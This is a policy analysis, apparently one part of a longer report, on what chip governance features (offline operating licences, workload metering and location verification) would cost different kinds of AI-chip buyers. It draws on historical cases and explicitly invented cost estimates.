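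Licences that expire unless renewed make accidental loss of access more likely, because an application can get lost or the issuing office can close. The US federal government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025. If a licence issuer closed for that long, every chip on weekly licences would stop working unless its owner held spare licences.

In other respects, an expiring licence is safer for the buyer than a remote shutdown command. A chip that can be shut down remotely needs a channel for receiving commands, and a hacker who learned to send them could stop a whole fleet at once. A licensed chip doesn't need that channel. Its owner also knows when the last licence will expire and has until then to complain, sue or find other machines.

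A month without chips costs a buyer the same whether or not the mechanism counts as a "kill switch", so the buyer has little reason to care about the label. It should care about p, the probability of an interruption, because licensing raises the risk of an accident and lowers the risk of a hack. It should care even more about how much warning it gets before an interruption.

### What a lapse would cost

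The figures in this example are invented. A neocloud rents out 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, and its licences lapse for 30 days. It loses

10,000 × $3 × 24 × 30 = $21.6 million.

If the chance of such a lapse is 1% a year, the expected loss is $216,000 a year, or $21.60 per chip. Over five years, that is $108 per chip, or about 0.27% of the price of a $40,000 chip.

The result is very different if the chips never run again. A 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $40,000 chip gives an expected loss of $400 per chip in the first year. If the chip loses a fifth of its original value each year, the expected loss over five years is $1,200.

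Whether either loss changes the purchase depends on A, the chip's advantage over the fallback option. If A is $5,000 and the licence has no other costs, the buyer would decline the chip once the risk of permanent loss reached about 4% a year, but would accept the risk of 30-day lapses until it reached 46% a year. A regulator that could credibly rule out long lapses would therefore remove most of the cost.

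These averages understate how averse a real buyer would be to the risk. Ordinary breakdowns are spread out. If each of the 10,000 chips had a separate 1% chance each year of failing for a month, about 100 would fail every year and the operator could budget for them. A licence lapse stops all the chips together, so it costs nothing in most years and $21.6 million in a bad one. If the operator owes its bank $15 million that month and has $5 million in cash, it defaults, and its owners may lose a company worth $100 million. A 1% chance of that loss works out to $100 per chip, compared with the earlier average of $22.

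Needing a licence would raise an operator's borrowing costs even if the licence never lapsed. Neoclouds often borrow against their chips, and a chip that needs a licence is poor collateral because a bank that repossesses it needs the licence too. If the operator borrowed $300 million, an extra half a percentage point of interest would cost it $1.5 million a year, or $150 per chip. Customers might also want a discount, even without a lapse. Taking 1% off the $3 hourly rent would cost the operator $263 a year on a chip that is always busy. These sums partly overlap, since the bank is charging for some of the same defaults, so adding them would overstate the total.

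The 1% is a guess. No issuer has run such a scheme for AI chips, so there is no record from which to estimate the risk, and much of it depends on politics. An American bank could reasonably put it near zero, unlike an operator in Kuala Lumpur. The Commerce Department's remote-access rule of November 2026, issued days after a scandal at Nvidia, also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports. The rule therefore affects honest operators in those countries who had done nothing to cause it.

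Those export licences govern shipments and transfers. If chips also needed licences to operate, a similar decision could stop machines that were already installed. This would happen just when replacements were hardest to buy, so p and the damage H would rise together. A buyer that multiplied a typical p by a typical H would therefore underestimate L.

### Hold-up

Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party to a deal has to invest first and the other can then demand better terms, because the investment is worth much less outside the deal. The economist Oliver Williamson did much of the work on how firms protect themselves against this.

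An issuer can't ask for much before the sale. If a $40,000 chip is worth $5,000 more to the buyer than its fallback, conditions that cost the buyer $6,000 would lose the sale. Once the buyer has paid, rejecting new conditions at renewal would leave it with a chip that doesn't run. It couldn't resell the chip for much either if the next owner needed a licence from the same issuer. The buyer would now accept almost any condition that cost less than replacing the chip, so the issuer can ask for perhaps eight times as much as before.

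An issuer might demand something other than money, such as a workload meter, an inspection or the end of a contract with a particular customer. It might want a trade concession from a foreign state. CNAS counts this flexibility as an advantage and imagines officials deploying new export rules "through a simple software update". This flexibility also means that buyers cannot know what the terms will be in the third year.

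Some license issuers have more reason to restrain themselves than others. A chipmaker wants to sell the same customer its next chips and would lose business if it used its control over licenses too aggressively. A government earns little from the sale, and an election can replace the officials who made the promise. The US government does want other countries to build their AI on American hardware, which gives it a reason to protect its reputation, but a buyer has to judge whether that reason will still restrain it in a crisis.

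Buyers may not be able to avoid licensing by choosing unlicensed chips, because Petrie proposes adding it to chips that customers already own. Governments could compel the update, or chipmakers could make it a condition of the warranty. If governments don't compel it, officials could still deny easy approval of future purchases to owners who refuse. Anyone who bought H100s without expecting a licence would then face new terms after the purchase. That prospect makes unlicensed chips a somewhat less attractive alternative to licensed ones.

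### What would reduce the risk

Long licences would reduce the risk of losing access, but a smuggler who diverted a chip just after a renewal could also use it for longer. The table shows what that use would be worth, valuing computing at the same $3 an hour.

| Length of licence | Licences needed over five years | Computing a smuggler gets before the chip stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | About 260 | $504 |
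| 30 days | About 61 | $2,160 |
| 90 days | About 20 | $6,480 |
| 1 year | 5 | $26,280 |

A one-year licence would let a smuggler recover about two-thirds of the price of a $40,000 chip, which is too much for a scheme meant to make smuggling pointless. This estimate assumes that the chip keeps its licence when it is off. In Petrie's basic design it doesn't, so a smuggler would lose the current licence by unplugging the chip to ship it. But an honest owner would also lose the licence in any power cut, so a one-year licence would not be much use.

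A stockpile of short licences avoids that problem, because a power cut wipes only the one in use. Twelve spare monthly licences would give the owner a year's protection. Petrie treats stockpiling as an attack, because it lets owners carry on after the issuer has stopped approving licences. He suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more. A cap on spares would be a reasonable compromise. With 90 days of spares, an operator could keep running through a lost application or a long government shutdown, and would have time to go to court. But a smuggler could use the same 90 days, because spares in the chip's memory travel with it.

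Having several licence issuers can raise or lower a buyer's risk of losing access, depending on how many must sign. Suppose there are three, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing to sign in a given year. The chance of a lapse is about 14% if all three must sign, but 0.7% if any two are enough. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule mainly as a defence against a stolen key, but it would also protect buyers from one hostile government. Under that rule, the United States would give up its veto. Buyers would benefit less if the three issuers were close allies who acted together, and whoever signs the firmware could still change the rule.

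A chip could also slow down when its licence expires. At a fifth of normal speed, a hospital might keep its most urgent work going, but a smuggler with 10,000 chips would still have the computing power of 2,000. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a chip can restrict one capability and leave the others alone. A better compromise may therefore be for the chip to disable its fast links to other chips when the licence expires, so that small jobs could continue but large training runs could not.

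Slowdowns are also easier to dispute than halts. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy says curbs on the Starshield satellite network are hampering his country's drone defences, but SpaceX denies throttling it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Owners of a licensed chip could prove it had been slowed only if the chip logged its own slowdowns.

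Contracts could require the issuer to renew a license unless a court found a violation, and to pay damages for a wrongful refusal. This would protect buyers fairly well against a chipmaker but badly against a government, which can pass a law that excuses the chipmaker from the contract. A foreign buyer might also have to sue in the issuer's own courts. A statute would give buyers stronger protection. CSIS reports that the draft Chip Security Act would prohibit features that could disable a chip's functions without due process. Applied to licensing, such a rule would slow the issuer down, which is a serious drawback if the purpose is to stop a dangerous training run within days.

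A capped stockpile of licences and a right of appeal would deal with most accidental losses of access, with little burden on the issuer. No remedy does much to protect a buyer from an issuer determined to cut it off, because the licence is useful against smugglers only if the issuer can cut off access.

### What buyers did when a supplier could cut them off

Buyers of other products already depend on suppliers that can withdraw service. On 18 July 2025, for example, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and Teams accounts, although Nayara had paid for its licences and neither the United States nor India had sanctioned it. Nayara switched to an Indian email provider and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service before the end of the month.

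Nayara lost a service it had paid for because of a political decision made somewhere neither company is based. A court in Nayara's own country seems to have helped. Nayara sued to get Microsoft's service back, which suggests that even after the cut-off it preferred Microsoft to the alternatives. A chip owner would be in a worse position, because a company can replace its email provider in a few days but not 10,000 GPUs.

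The International Criminal Court reacted more strongly to a smaller loss. After the United States imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. This is good evidence that fear of losing access can drive a buyer away. But the court faced an unusually high risk of losing access because it was a direct target of American sanctions, and it had a usable substitute that it could install on its existing computers.

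The F-35 fighter is closer to an AI chip because it is costly American hardware with few substitutes. In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, politicians in several allied countries asked whether it could switch off their jets remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that any kill switch existed. Many analysts replied that the United States didn't need one, because the jets would slowly become less useful unless it kept supplying software updates, mission data and spare parts.

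Buyers then made different choices. Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 F-35s, and Spain ruled out the jet in August 2025 in favour of European aircraft. Denmark, whose territory of Greenland President Trump had said he wanted, announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 more. Denmark almost certainly saw some risk of losing access, but it already flew the F-35, and European manufacturers had no stealth fighter to offer. Spain's decision is weaker evidence of aversion to that risk than it seems, because Spain also wanted the work to go to European factories.

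These cases are famous because something went wrong. Nearly all of Microsoft's hundreds of millions of paying users have never lost access for political reasons. Data-centre operators are also used to revocable licences. Nvidia's virtual-GPU software lets several virtual machines share one GPU, and each machine borrows a licence from a licence server, typically for a day at a time. A machine that can't get a licence runs at full speed for about 20 minutes, and then the software slows it in stages. Many companies accept these terms without complaining publicly.

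Customers have good reasons to accept Nvidia's software licensing. They can run the licence server in their own building with no connection to Nvidia, so they hold their licences on site for the whole term they have paid for. If a licence expires, the machine slows down but the chip keeps running, and customers who dislike the terms can use the GPU without the software. Nvidia also has an incentive to renew licences because it makes money from renewals. A government licence might offer none of these protections.

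Licences built into hardware are rarer, but CNAS says they already exist in some commercial settings. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, which charges customers to unlock certain processor functions. If an On Demand purchase went wrong, the buyer would lose an extra feature, whereas the buyer of a licensed AI chip could lose the whole machine. Commercial licences show that operators can handle the paperwork, so M, the cost of administration, is probably small, but they provide little evidence of how buyers would value the risk of a political refusal.

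### Foster's plan for operating licences

Representative Foster, a Democrat, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America and Infobae. The licence issuer could then stop a diverted chip from working, a power the Chip Security Act does not give anyone.

The idea dates back to at least May 2025, when Foster said he wanted the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from booting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Reuters noted that the boot lock would be harder to build. The House bill that followed ten days later included only the location check, and CSIS says the draft postponed slowing chips down until after a feasibility study. Foster would now be asking Congress for a measure that the bill's drafters avoided.

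His chances are hard to judge. His party will control the House from January, which should at least help him get a hearing. But The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* lists four other chip export proposals already competing for attention, including tracking and limits on remote access, and none of them would make a chip stop working.

How much buyers would mind depends on details that Foster has not published. In 2025 he spoke of chips that would not boot without a licence. A running chip could then keep working until its next restart, and an owner who feared a refusal would avoid restarting it. In the recent accounts, each chip verifies its licence before it connects, but it is unclear whether that means to a network or to other chips. Neither version necessarily includes Petrie's allowance, which runs down as the chip works and which the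 owner must keep renewing. If a chip needed only one licence for its whole life, the issuer could not use renewals to make new demands, and most of the hold-up problem would disappear.

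## Workload metering and what it exposes

A chip on an operating licence has to count its own work, but the count can stay inside the chip. Workload metering sends some of that information to an outside party, so its main drawback for the buyer is that it exposes their work. How much it exposes depends on what the meter records. The least revealing meters record only hours of use. Others count operations, or distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The most revealing meters support claims about a particular training run, such as how much computation it took or which data went into it.

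| What the meter records | Records it needs | Who sees them | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | Bills or job schedules | The cloud provider, or the owner of the machines | In daily use |
| Total operations | Hours and chip speed for an estimate; a signed counter on the chip for an exact figure | The provider can estimate; a regulator would receive the signed count | Estimates work now; secure counters need research |
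| Training or inference | Readings of power, temperature and memory use | Whoever runs the classifier | Works in tests and with cooperative clouds |
| Facts about one training run | Saved states of the model, records of its data and training steps | An auditor, at least for the parts it checks | Research designs |

### Hours and operations

Cloud companies already meter hours of use because they bill by the hour. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how these companies could help regulate AI, found that they also log power consumption and traffic between machines to keep their clusters working properly. Ansari thinks regulators could use such records today. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, and no provider keeps records of chips that a company runs itself.

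A regulator can turn hours into operations without adding anything to the chip. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. If a customer rents 10,000 of them for 17 days and achieves 40% of that peak speed, the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 17 × 86,400 ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations.

The customer might achieve anything from 30% to 50%, so the total estimated from the bill is accurate to within about 25%. That total covers everything the customer ran in those 17 days, so it is roughly an upper limit for any single model.

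An exact count needs a meter on the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which the chip collects the measurements in a protected area and signs them with its private key. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. But engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner because firmware can access them.

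### Training, inference and the 95% figure

Training and inference leave different physical traces. Training runs data through a model (the forward pass), calculates how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and updates the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass. A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, can learn to distinguish the two using a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use.

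Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using data from an MIT computing cluster. The figure originated in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) and reached Ansari through *Governing Through the Cloud*. The 2022 study tested whether a classifier could identify which neural network a job was running. It did not test whether the classifier could distinguish AI training from other workloads, because all 3,430 labelled jobs in the data were AI training jobs, according to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The jobs covered ten families of network in 26 variants, and all ran on one cluster with Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017.

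The test may also have been easier than it looks. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. Weiss and colleagues split the recordings at random within each class, apparently without keeping those from one job together. Some test recordings may therefore have come from the same jobs as the training recordings.

The original finding is more worrying for a buyer than the version in Ansari's taxonomy. Seven coarse readings per GPU, including memory use, temperature and power, were enough to identify the network. A classifier could not identify a secret architecture that was missing from its training data, but a competitor would still learn something from a close match with a known one.

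Two newer studies do test whether a chip is training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine standard readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy when nobody had tampered with the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Both studies found that an operator can disguise training to make it harder to detect. Neither study used more than eight GPUs at a time, whereas a frontier developer trains on tens of thousands.

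The probe burdens the buyer in a way that software does not, because an auditor needs physical access to the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably also have to monitor the site continuously. More detailed software readings can slow the buyer's jobs. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method based on Nvidia's profiling tool that adds at least 1,200% to a job's running time, which no operator would accept on a working cluster.

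Even 98% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught about 99% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other runs. If a cloud runs 100 training jobs and 10,000 other jobs, the classifier would flag about 99 of the training jobs and 306 of the others, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. The cloud could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only customers with thousands of chips. The main harm to an innocent customer is the investigation that follows a false alarm, because the simplest way to prove that a job wasn't training is to show somebody the code.

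### Claims about one training run

A regulator may want to confirm how much computation went into a model, or that its developer left out a prohibited dataset or ran a safety test. Hours of chip use set an upper limit on the computation. If the developer used no other chips, that limit can be enough to show that the model stayed below a threshold. Hours of use don't show whether the developer left out the dataset or ran the test, and *Governing Through the Cloud* concluded in 2024 that a cloud company could not verify such details without looking at its customers' code or data.

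Most designs rely on records that the developer makes during training. In one that Ansari describes, the chip's firmware periodically saves a copy of the model's weights (the values of its parameters) and computes a short digital fingerprint of each copy. Inspectors later check the logs of selected chips against the developer's account of the training run. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record of every training step, which verifiers would occasionally challenge.

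A zero-knowledge proof would be better for the developer, because it convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *ZKBoost* (2026) constructs such a proof for training with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees that needs far less computation than a large language model. According to Ansari's taxonomy, these proofs are still too inefficient for training at frontier scale. For now, a developer that wants to prove much about a training run has to let somebody see part of it.

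### What a bare total reveals

A total number of operations seems harmless, since it contains no code, data or weights. But a competitor can use it to estimate the size of a model. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token, a word or piece of a word. The backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. Training therefore needs about six operations per parameter per token:

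C ≈ 6 × N × T

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens.

The competitor knows C and needs a guess about T. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the best model from about 20 tokens per parameter. If the competitor assumes that T = 20N, then

C ≈ 120 × N², so N ≈ √(C / 120).

For the customer with 6 × 10^24 operations, the competitor would guess that the model has about 220 billion parameters and was trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens.

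The guess is much less accurate if the developer chose another ratio, as many do because a smaller model trained on more data costs less to run. The same total fits all the models in this table.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 450 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| 20 | 220 billion | 4.5 trillion |
| 100 | 100 billion | 10 trillion |
| 500 | 45 billion | 22 trillion |

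If the competitor does not know where in this range the ratio lies, the estimate of the model's size is uncertain by a factor of ten. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and N counts only those, so the whole model may be several times larger than N. The total may also include failed runs and experiments.

A total reveals more when the competitor knows something else about the model. Suppose the competitor works out from the finished model's speed and price that N is about 100 billion. The total then implies 10 trillion training tokens, a figure the developer may have wanted to keep secret.

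Replacing the exact count with hours would protect the developer very little. The estimate from the cloud bill was uncertain by about 25%, which adds only about 12% to the uncertainty about the model's size. Either way, the model's size stays secret mainly because the ratio is unknown. A hospital that runs a published model has no such secret, since anyone can look up the model's size.

### What the timing reveals

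A meter that reports every hour exposes more than one that reports a single total. If 10,000 chips run at a steady load for 17 days and the load then drops, a competitor who sees the readings may conclude that a training run has finished and bring forward its own launch. The drop is weak evidence of a release date, because the run may have failed or the developer may spend months testing the model.

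Hourly figures are a better guide to customer demand. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that uses 2 × 10^23 operations a day is processing about a trillion tokens a day. An outsider who doesn't know the model's size can still follow the trend. A 30% rise in a month suggests 30% more use, although the developer might instead have switched to a larger model or be generating text to train the next one. An investor who saw the rise could trade on it before the company published its results. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats inference compute as a sign of how widely a company has deployed a model, so a regulator interested in deployment would want the same figures as the investor.

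Reporting less often, and with a delay, is a simple way to remove much of this exposure. A quarterly total delivered three months late would do little to help a competitor planning a launch, but a regulator could still use it to check a company's past declarations. It would not help the regulator stop a training run in progress.

### Ways to report less

The simplest way to hide the total number of operations used in training is to report only whether it crossed a threshold. A developer that used 6 × 10^24 operations would report only that it was below the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that implies a model with fewer than about 290 billion parameters, which is true of nearly every model trained so far. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how chips could combine their signed records into a statement that a model took fewer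 than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact figure.

The more often the regulator asks whether a developer's total compute exceeds a threshold, the more it learns about the exact figure. Ten yes-or-no questions with well-chosen thresholds would narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range, and daily answers would reveal the date on which the developer crossed a threshold. A law that fixed one threshold and one reporting date would prevent both. The regulator would still have to trust that the total includes every chip the developer used, and the developer would have to trust the system that adds up the figures not to leak the exact total.

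Commitments hide records until an audit. The company computes a short code from each record, mixed with a random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and hands over the code. The company can't change the record later because the code would no longer match. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, which lets a company reveal one committed entry and prove that it is genuine without revealing the rest. In *OVIG* (2026), the company commits to saved states of the model after training, and only then learns which intervals the auditors want to open.

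Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 10 of them. An auditor who opens 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If the developer falsifies 100, the chance is above 99%. The other 950 intervals stay secret in both cases. An auditor can therefore catch large falsifications without seeing most of the work, but catching small ones reliably requires opening more intervals, which exposes more of the developer's work.

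Auditors have to see a saved state to check it, and the developer may object to showing them even one, because a state from late in the run is nearly as valuable as the finished model. *OVIG* also assumes a public training task with a data schedule that the auditors can reconstruct, whereas a frontier developer would want to keep its data secret. The check could instead run on a cluster that both sides trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre for international agreements that the participating states would verify together. This protects the developer only if the states verify the data centre well, and it doesn't address training runs that the developer never recorded.

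Under FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which could read everything going in and out of the chip. It would check the data against agreed rules and send out only the result. No outsider would receive the weights or the training data, and the exact metered total could stay in the enclosure too.

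FlexHEG requires more trust than an ordinary meter in one respect, because its guarantee processor can read the weights and a counter that reports hours cannot. The buyer has to trust the processor's software and whoever can update it. The designers want the processor to be open source so that buyers can inspect it, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips should reject any update that several countries have not approved. These measures would help protect against a quiet change in the rules, but they would not help a buyer who suspected a flaw that all the inspectors had missed.

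A regulator has to trust the enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that for verification alone, the enclosure needs only to reveal tampering. To guarantee how owners will use the chips in future, it would also have to permanently disable a chip if someone tampered with it. A buyer that feared false alarms would much prefer an enclosure that only reveals tampering, since a false alarm would lead to an inspection rather than the loss of a $40,000 chip.

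FlexHEG is also unfinished. According to Ansari, its designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect strong physical security could take several years. Nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip down by handling all its traffic. A buyer choosing chips today can't count on FlexHEG to reduce E.

### Measurement or its recipient

Buyers may resist metering more than location checks or licences, because only metering measures the work itself, though no study has tested this. Many companies already let outsiders measure their computing, so they presumably don't object to measurement as such.

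Cloud tenants are the clearest case of buyers who already accept metering. Their provider knows which chips they rent and for how long, and often how much power the machines use. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws on six interviews with cloud companies, reports that providers often collect such technical data to understand what customers run and to improve the service. Providers also share some customer records with other companies, for instance to prevent fraud. Even frontier developers accept metering by a competitor. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which sells rival models and can see how many chips Anthropic uses. Sending a regulator the same record of hours would require no new measurement, so any extra resistance must come from who receives the record and what they might do with it.

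Tenants have little choice, however, because a company that rents by the hour can't hide those hours from the provider. Their acceptance shows that they value the service more than they mind the exposure, though they may still mind it a lot. Providers also do not normally inspect code, data or weights, so tenants' acceptance doesn't show how they would react to a meter that did.

Owners have more choice over metering. Some operators of Nvidia chips installed the company's Fleet Intelligence software before Nvidia required it of anyone. The software reads power and temperature to find faults, and Rahman and Tajdari used the same two readings, among others, to detect training. The same data could therefore help an engineer find a faulty fan or a regulator find an undeclared training run. Those operators accepted the measurement when it helped them, but it is unknown how many would have agreed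 to share the readings with a government, or even with Nvidia.

A cloud provider's promises to its customers may matter more to it than its own secrets. Providers' terms generally forbid them to look at customer data without permission, except to keep the cluster running or when the law compels them. Hours and power readings usually do not count as customer data, but *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that some metadata could expose details of that data. The MIT classifier, which recognised networks from similar readings, suggests the warning is justified. A provider that volunteered such readings to a regulator might break its contracts, or at least lose customers who thought it had. If the law required it to hand them over, the exception in its terms would probably apply, and its competitors would have to do the same. Providers might therefore resist a voluntary meter more than a compulsory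 one.

Workload metering could expose less about individual customers if it reported one total for a whole data centre instead of a figure for each customer. This works where hundreds of tenants share the machines, but not where one AI developer rents the entire building, because the building's total is then that developer's total.

These cases suggest that buyers don't object to measurement itself, at least when it covers only hours and power. They seem to care more about who receives the data and what they get in return. But objections to measurement and to the recipient overlap, because a record made for one recipient can reach another. A hacker may steal it, a court may demand it, or a later government may use it for something else. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that chips share data only with the owner's knowledge and consent, which would reassure a company more about the first recipient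 than about later ones. A buyer with a valuable secret could reasonably prefer that no record exist.

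## Which feature each kind of buyer resists most

An ordinary company probably minds location verification least, because it discloses little, while licensing puts the buyer's access at risk and metering exposes the buyer's work. This is not true of a smuggler. A government and an AI developer would probably disagree about whether licensing or metering is worse.

Expert opinion is the nearest thing to direct evidence. RAND, an American research institute, held a workshop with 13 experts in April 2024 on governance features in AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues drew on a different workshop for their report, which discusses concerns about privacy and intellectual property. Specialists can spot objections that an outsider would miss, but 13 people can't show how common an objection is among thousands of buyers, and a specialist's prediction that banks will dislike a meter doesn't show that any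 bank has refused one. For now, any ranking has to rest mostly on what each kind of buyer stands to lose.

### Invented costs for four buyers

All figures in this table are invented. Each is the total cost of one feature over five years for one $40,000 chip.

| Buyer | Location verification | Offline licensing | Workload metering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | $50 | $600 | $1,500 |
| Foreign state | $500 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
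| Frontier developer | $50 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Diverter | $20,000 | $20,000 | $3,000 |

The enterprise and the frontier developer lose most from metering, and the foreign state loses most from licensing. The diverter loses most from licensing and location verification, which hurt it equally. Every other buyer loses least from location verification.

The licensing figures for the three lawful buyers are based on guesses about political risk. In the earlier licensing example, a 1% annual chance of losing a chip for good cost its owner $1,200 over five years. At that rate, $600 for an enterprise corresponds to an estimated annual chance of 0.5%, $2,000 for a developer to about 1.7%, and $6,000 for a state to 5%. A state on good terms with the issuer might estimate 1%, which would reduce its licensing cost to $1,200 and make metering, at $2,000, its largest cost.

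The metering figures are the least certain, because a meter can be anything from a monthly count of hours to a record of every training step, and because the harm per chip may depend on how many chips the buyer owns. Metering harms buyers by exposing a secret, which may be worth the same however many chips they have, so the harm per chip would fall as they bought more. The potential loss from licensing grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

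### Enterprises

An enterprise's $50 for location verification mostly covers software upkeep, since the address of a hospital's data centre is rarely secret. The $1,500 per chip for metering needs more justification. For a hospital group with 100 chips, the total is $150,000, the expected cost of a 1% chance of a $15 million leak. A meter could plausibly create that risk if a false alarm led an inspector to look at patient records. If the meter only counted hours, it could not create that risk, and the hospital would mind licensing most.

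Administrative work may put off enterprises more than any of these risks. *Drivers and barriers for secure hardware adoption across ecosystem stakeholders* (Tomlinson, Parkin and Shaikh, 2022) examines how companies decide whether to adopt security chips, which store keys, encrypt data or check a device's firmware at startup. It draws on 23 interviews, held between April and July 2021, with 25 senior people, mostly in the UK, who were recruited with the help of two trade associations. Interviewees often named cost, complexity and a lack of expertise as barriers. One said nearly every customer first asked how complicated the product was. Another doubted that a busy data centre would ever plug a new card into every server, and thought a software patch much easier. By that reasoning, a location check that runs as software would meet less resistance than a meter that needs new hardware.

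Every interviewee cited regulation or standards as a reason to adopt security chips, and some thought it was the only significant one. One said, "unless it's compliance related, it's a nice to have". Enterprises may therefore adopt a governed chip only when a law or a large customer requires it. This suggests that many would comply without resistance if the paperwork were light, though their compliance would not show that the feature placed no burden on them.

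The interviews are only a loose analogy because they concern security chips, which protect their owners, while governance features protect other people from the owner. Enterprises are probably less willing to pay for that. Only four of the 25 interviewees represented end users, and 11 worked in design and manufacturing, so much of the testimony about buyers came from people who sell to them. One seller also warned that buyers say they care about security and then buy the cheapest device, so their stated dislike of meters may be just as unreliable.

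### Frontier developers

A frontier developer can't easily hide a data centre that draws as much power as a city, so a location check gives outsiders little new information. The developer's exposure to licensing is harder to judge. An American developer has less reason than a foreign one to fear sanctions, but it is the kind of buyer whose training runs a regulator might want to stop. Petrie's proposal to withhold licences after the discovery of dangerous capabilities is aimed at such companies, and the $2,000 figure allows for that risk.

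At $5,000 per chip, a developer with 100,000 chips would expect to lose $500 million from metering, the equivalent of a 5% chance of losing a $10 billion lead over its rivals. A count of operations alone would not justify that estimate, since a rival could use it to infer the model's size only roughly. Saved copies of the model or details of the training method might justify it. If the regulator asked only whether a training run had crossed a threshold, the cost of metering might fall to a few hundred dollars per chip, and licensing would become the developer's main objection.

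The cost of metering per chip also depends on how many chips the buyer has. If the developer grew to a million chips and still expected to lose $500 million from exposed secrets, metering would cost it $500 per chip, a quarter of the figure for licensing. A start-up with 2,000 chips and a new training method might expect to lose $20 million from exposure, or $10,000 per chip. In practice, a company's secrets probably become more valuable as it grows, so the real difference would be smaller. Still, small developers may object most strongly to metering, and regulators have the least reason to meter them. Exempting small clusters would sacrifice little oversight and benefit these developers a lot.

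### Neoclouds and their lenders

The table has no row for neoclouds because their costs depend heavily on their debts and tenants. A neocloud has few secrets of its own about what its chips compute, but its customers may have many. If it leases a whole building to one AI developer, it takes on much of the developer's aversion to metering, because the developer can demand lower rent or go elsewhere. A neocloud with hundreds of small tenants can avoid most of this problem by reporting only the building's total.

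Licensing costs a neocloud more if it has borrowed against its chips. In the earlier example, an extra half a percentage point of interest cost $150 per chip a year, or $750 over five years, which alone is more than the enterprise's $600. If tenants also wanted 1% off the rent, the neocloud would lose another $1,300 or so. A neocloud with no debt and long contracts might face neither cost. Neoclouds with heavy debt and many small tenants would therefore resist licensing most, while those with one secretive tenant would resist metering most.

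Lenders have revealed little about how they see the risk. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that Core42, the cloud division of the Emirati AI company G42, secured $550 million in financing from HSBC in June 2026. Core42's chip supply depends on Washington, so the loan shows that a company in this position can borrow. But Core42 is building data centres in the United States, where export rules matter less, and its chips do not need a licence to run. Without knowing the interest rate, we also cannot tell whether HSBC charged extra for political risk.

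### Diverters

Suppose a diverter can buy a chip for $40,000 and sell it to a customer in China for $60,000. A feature that prevents the sale costs the diverter its $20,000 profit. The diverter can avoid losing much more by selling the chip lawfully for about what it paid. The table therefore gives the same figure for location verification and licensing, although diverters would differ in which they fear more.

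A smuggler who sells once through a disposable shell company and then disappears has little to fear from location verification, because the chip keeps working. Offline licensing is much worse for this smuggler, because no customer will pay $60,000 for a chip that stops working within a week.

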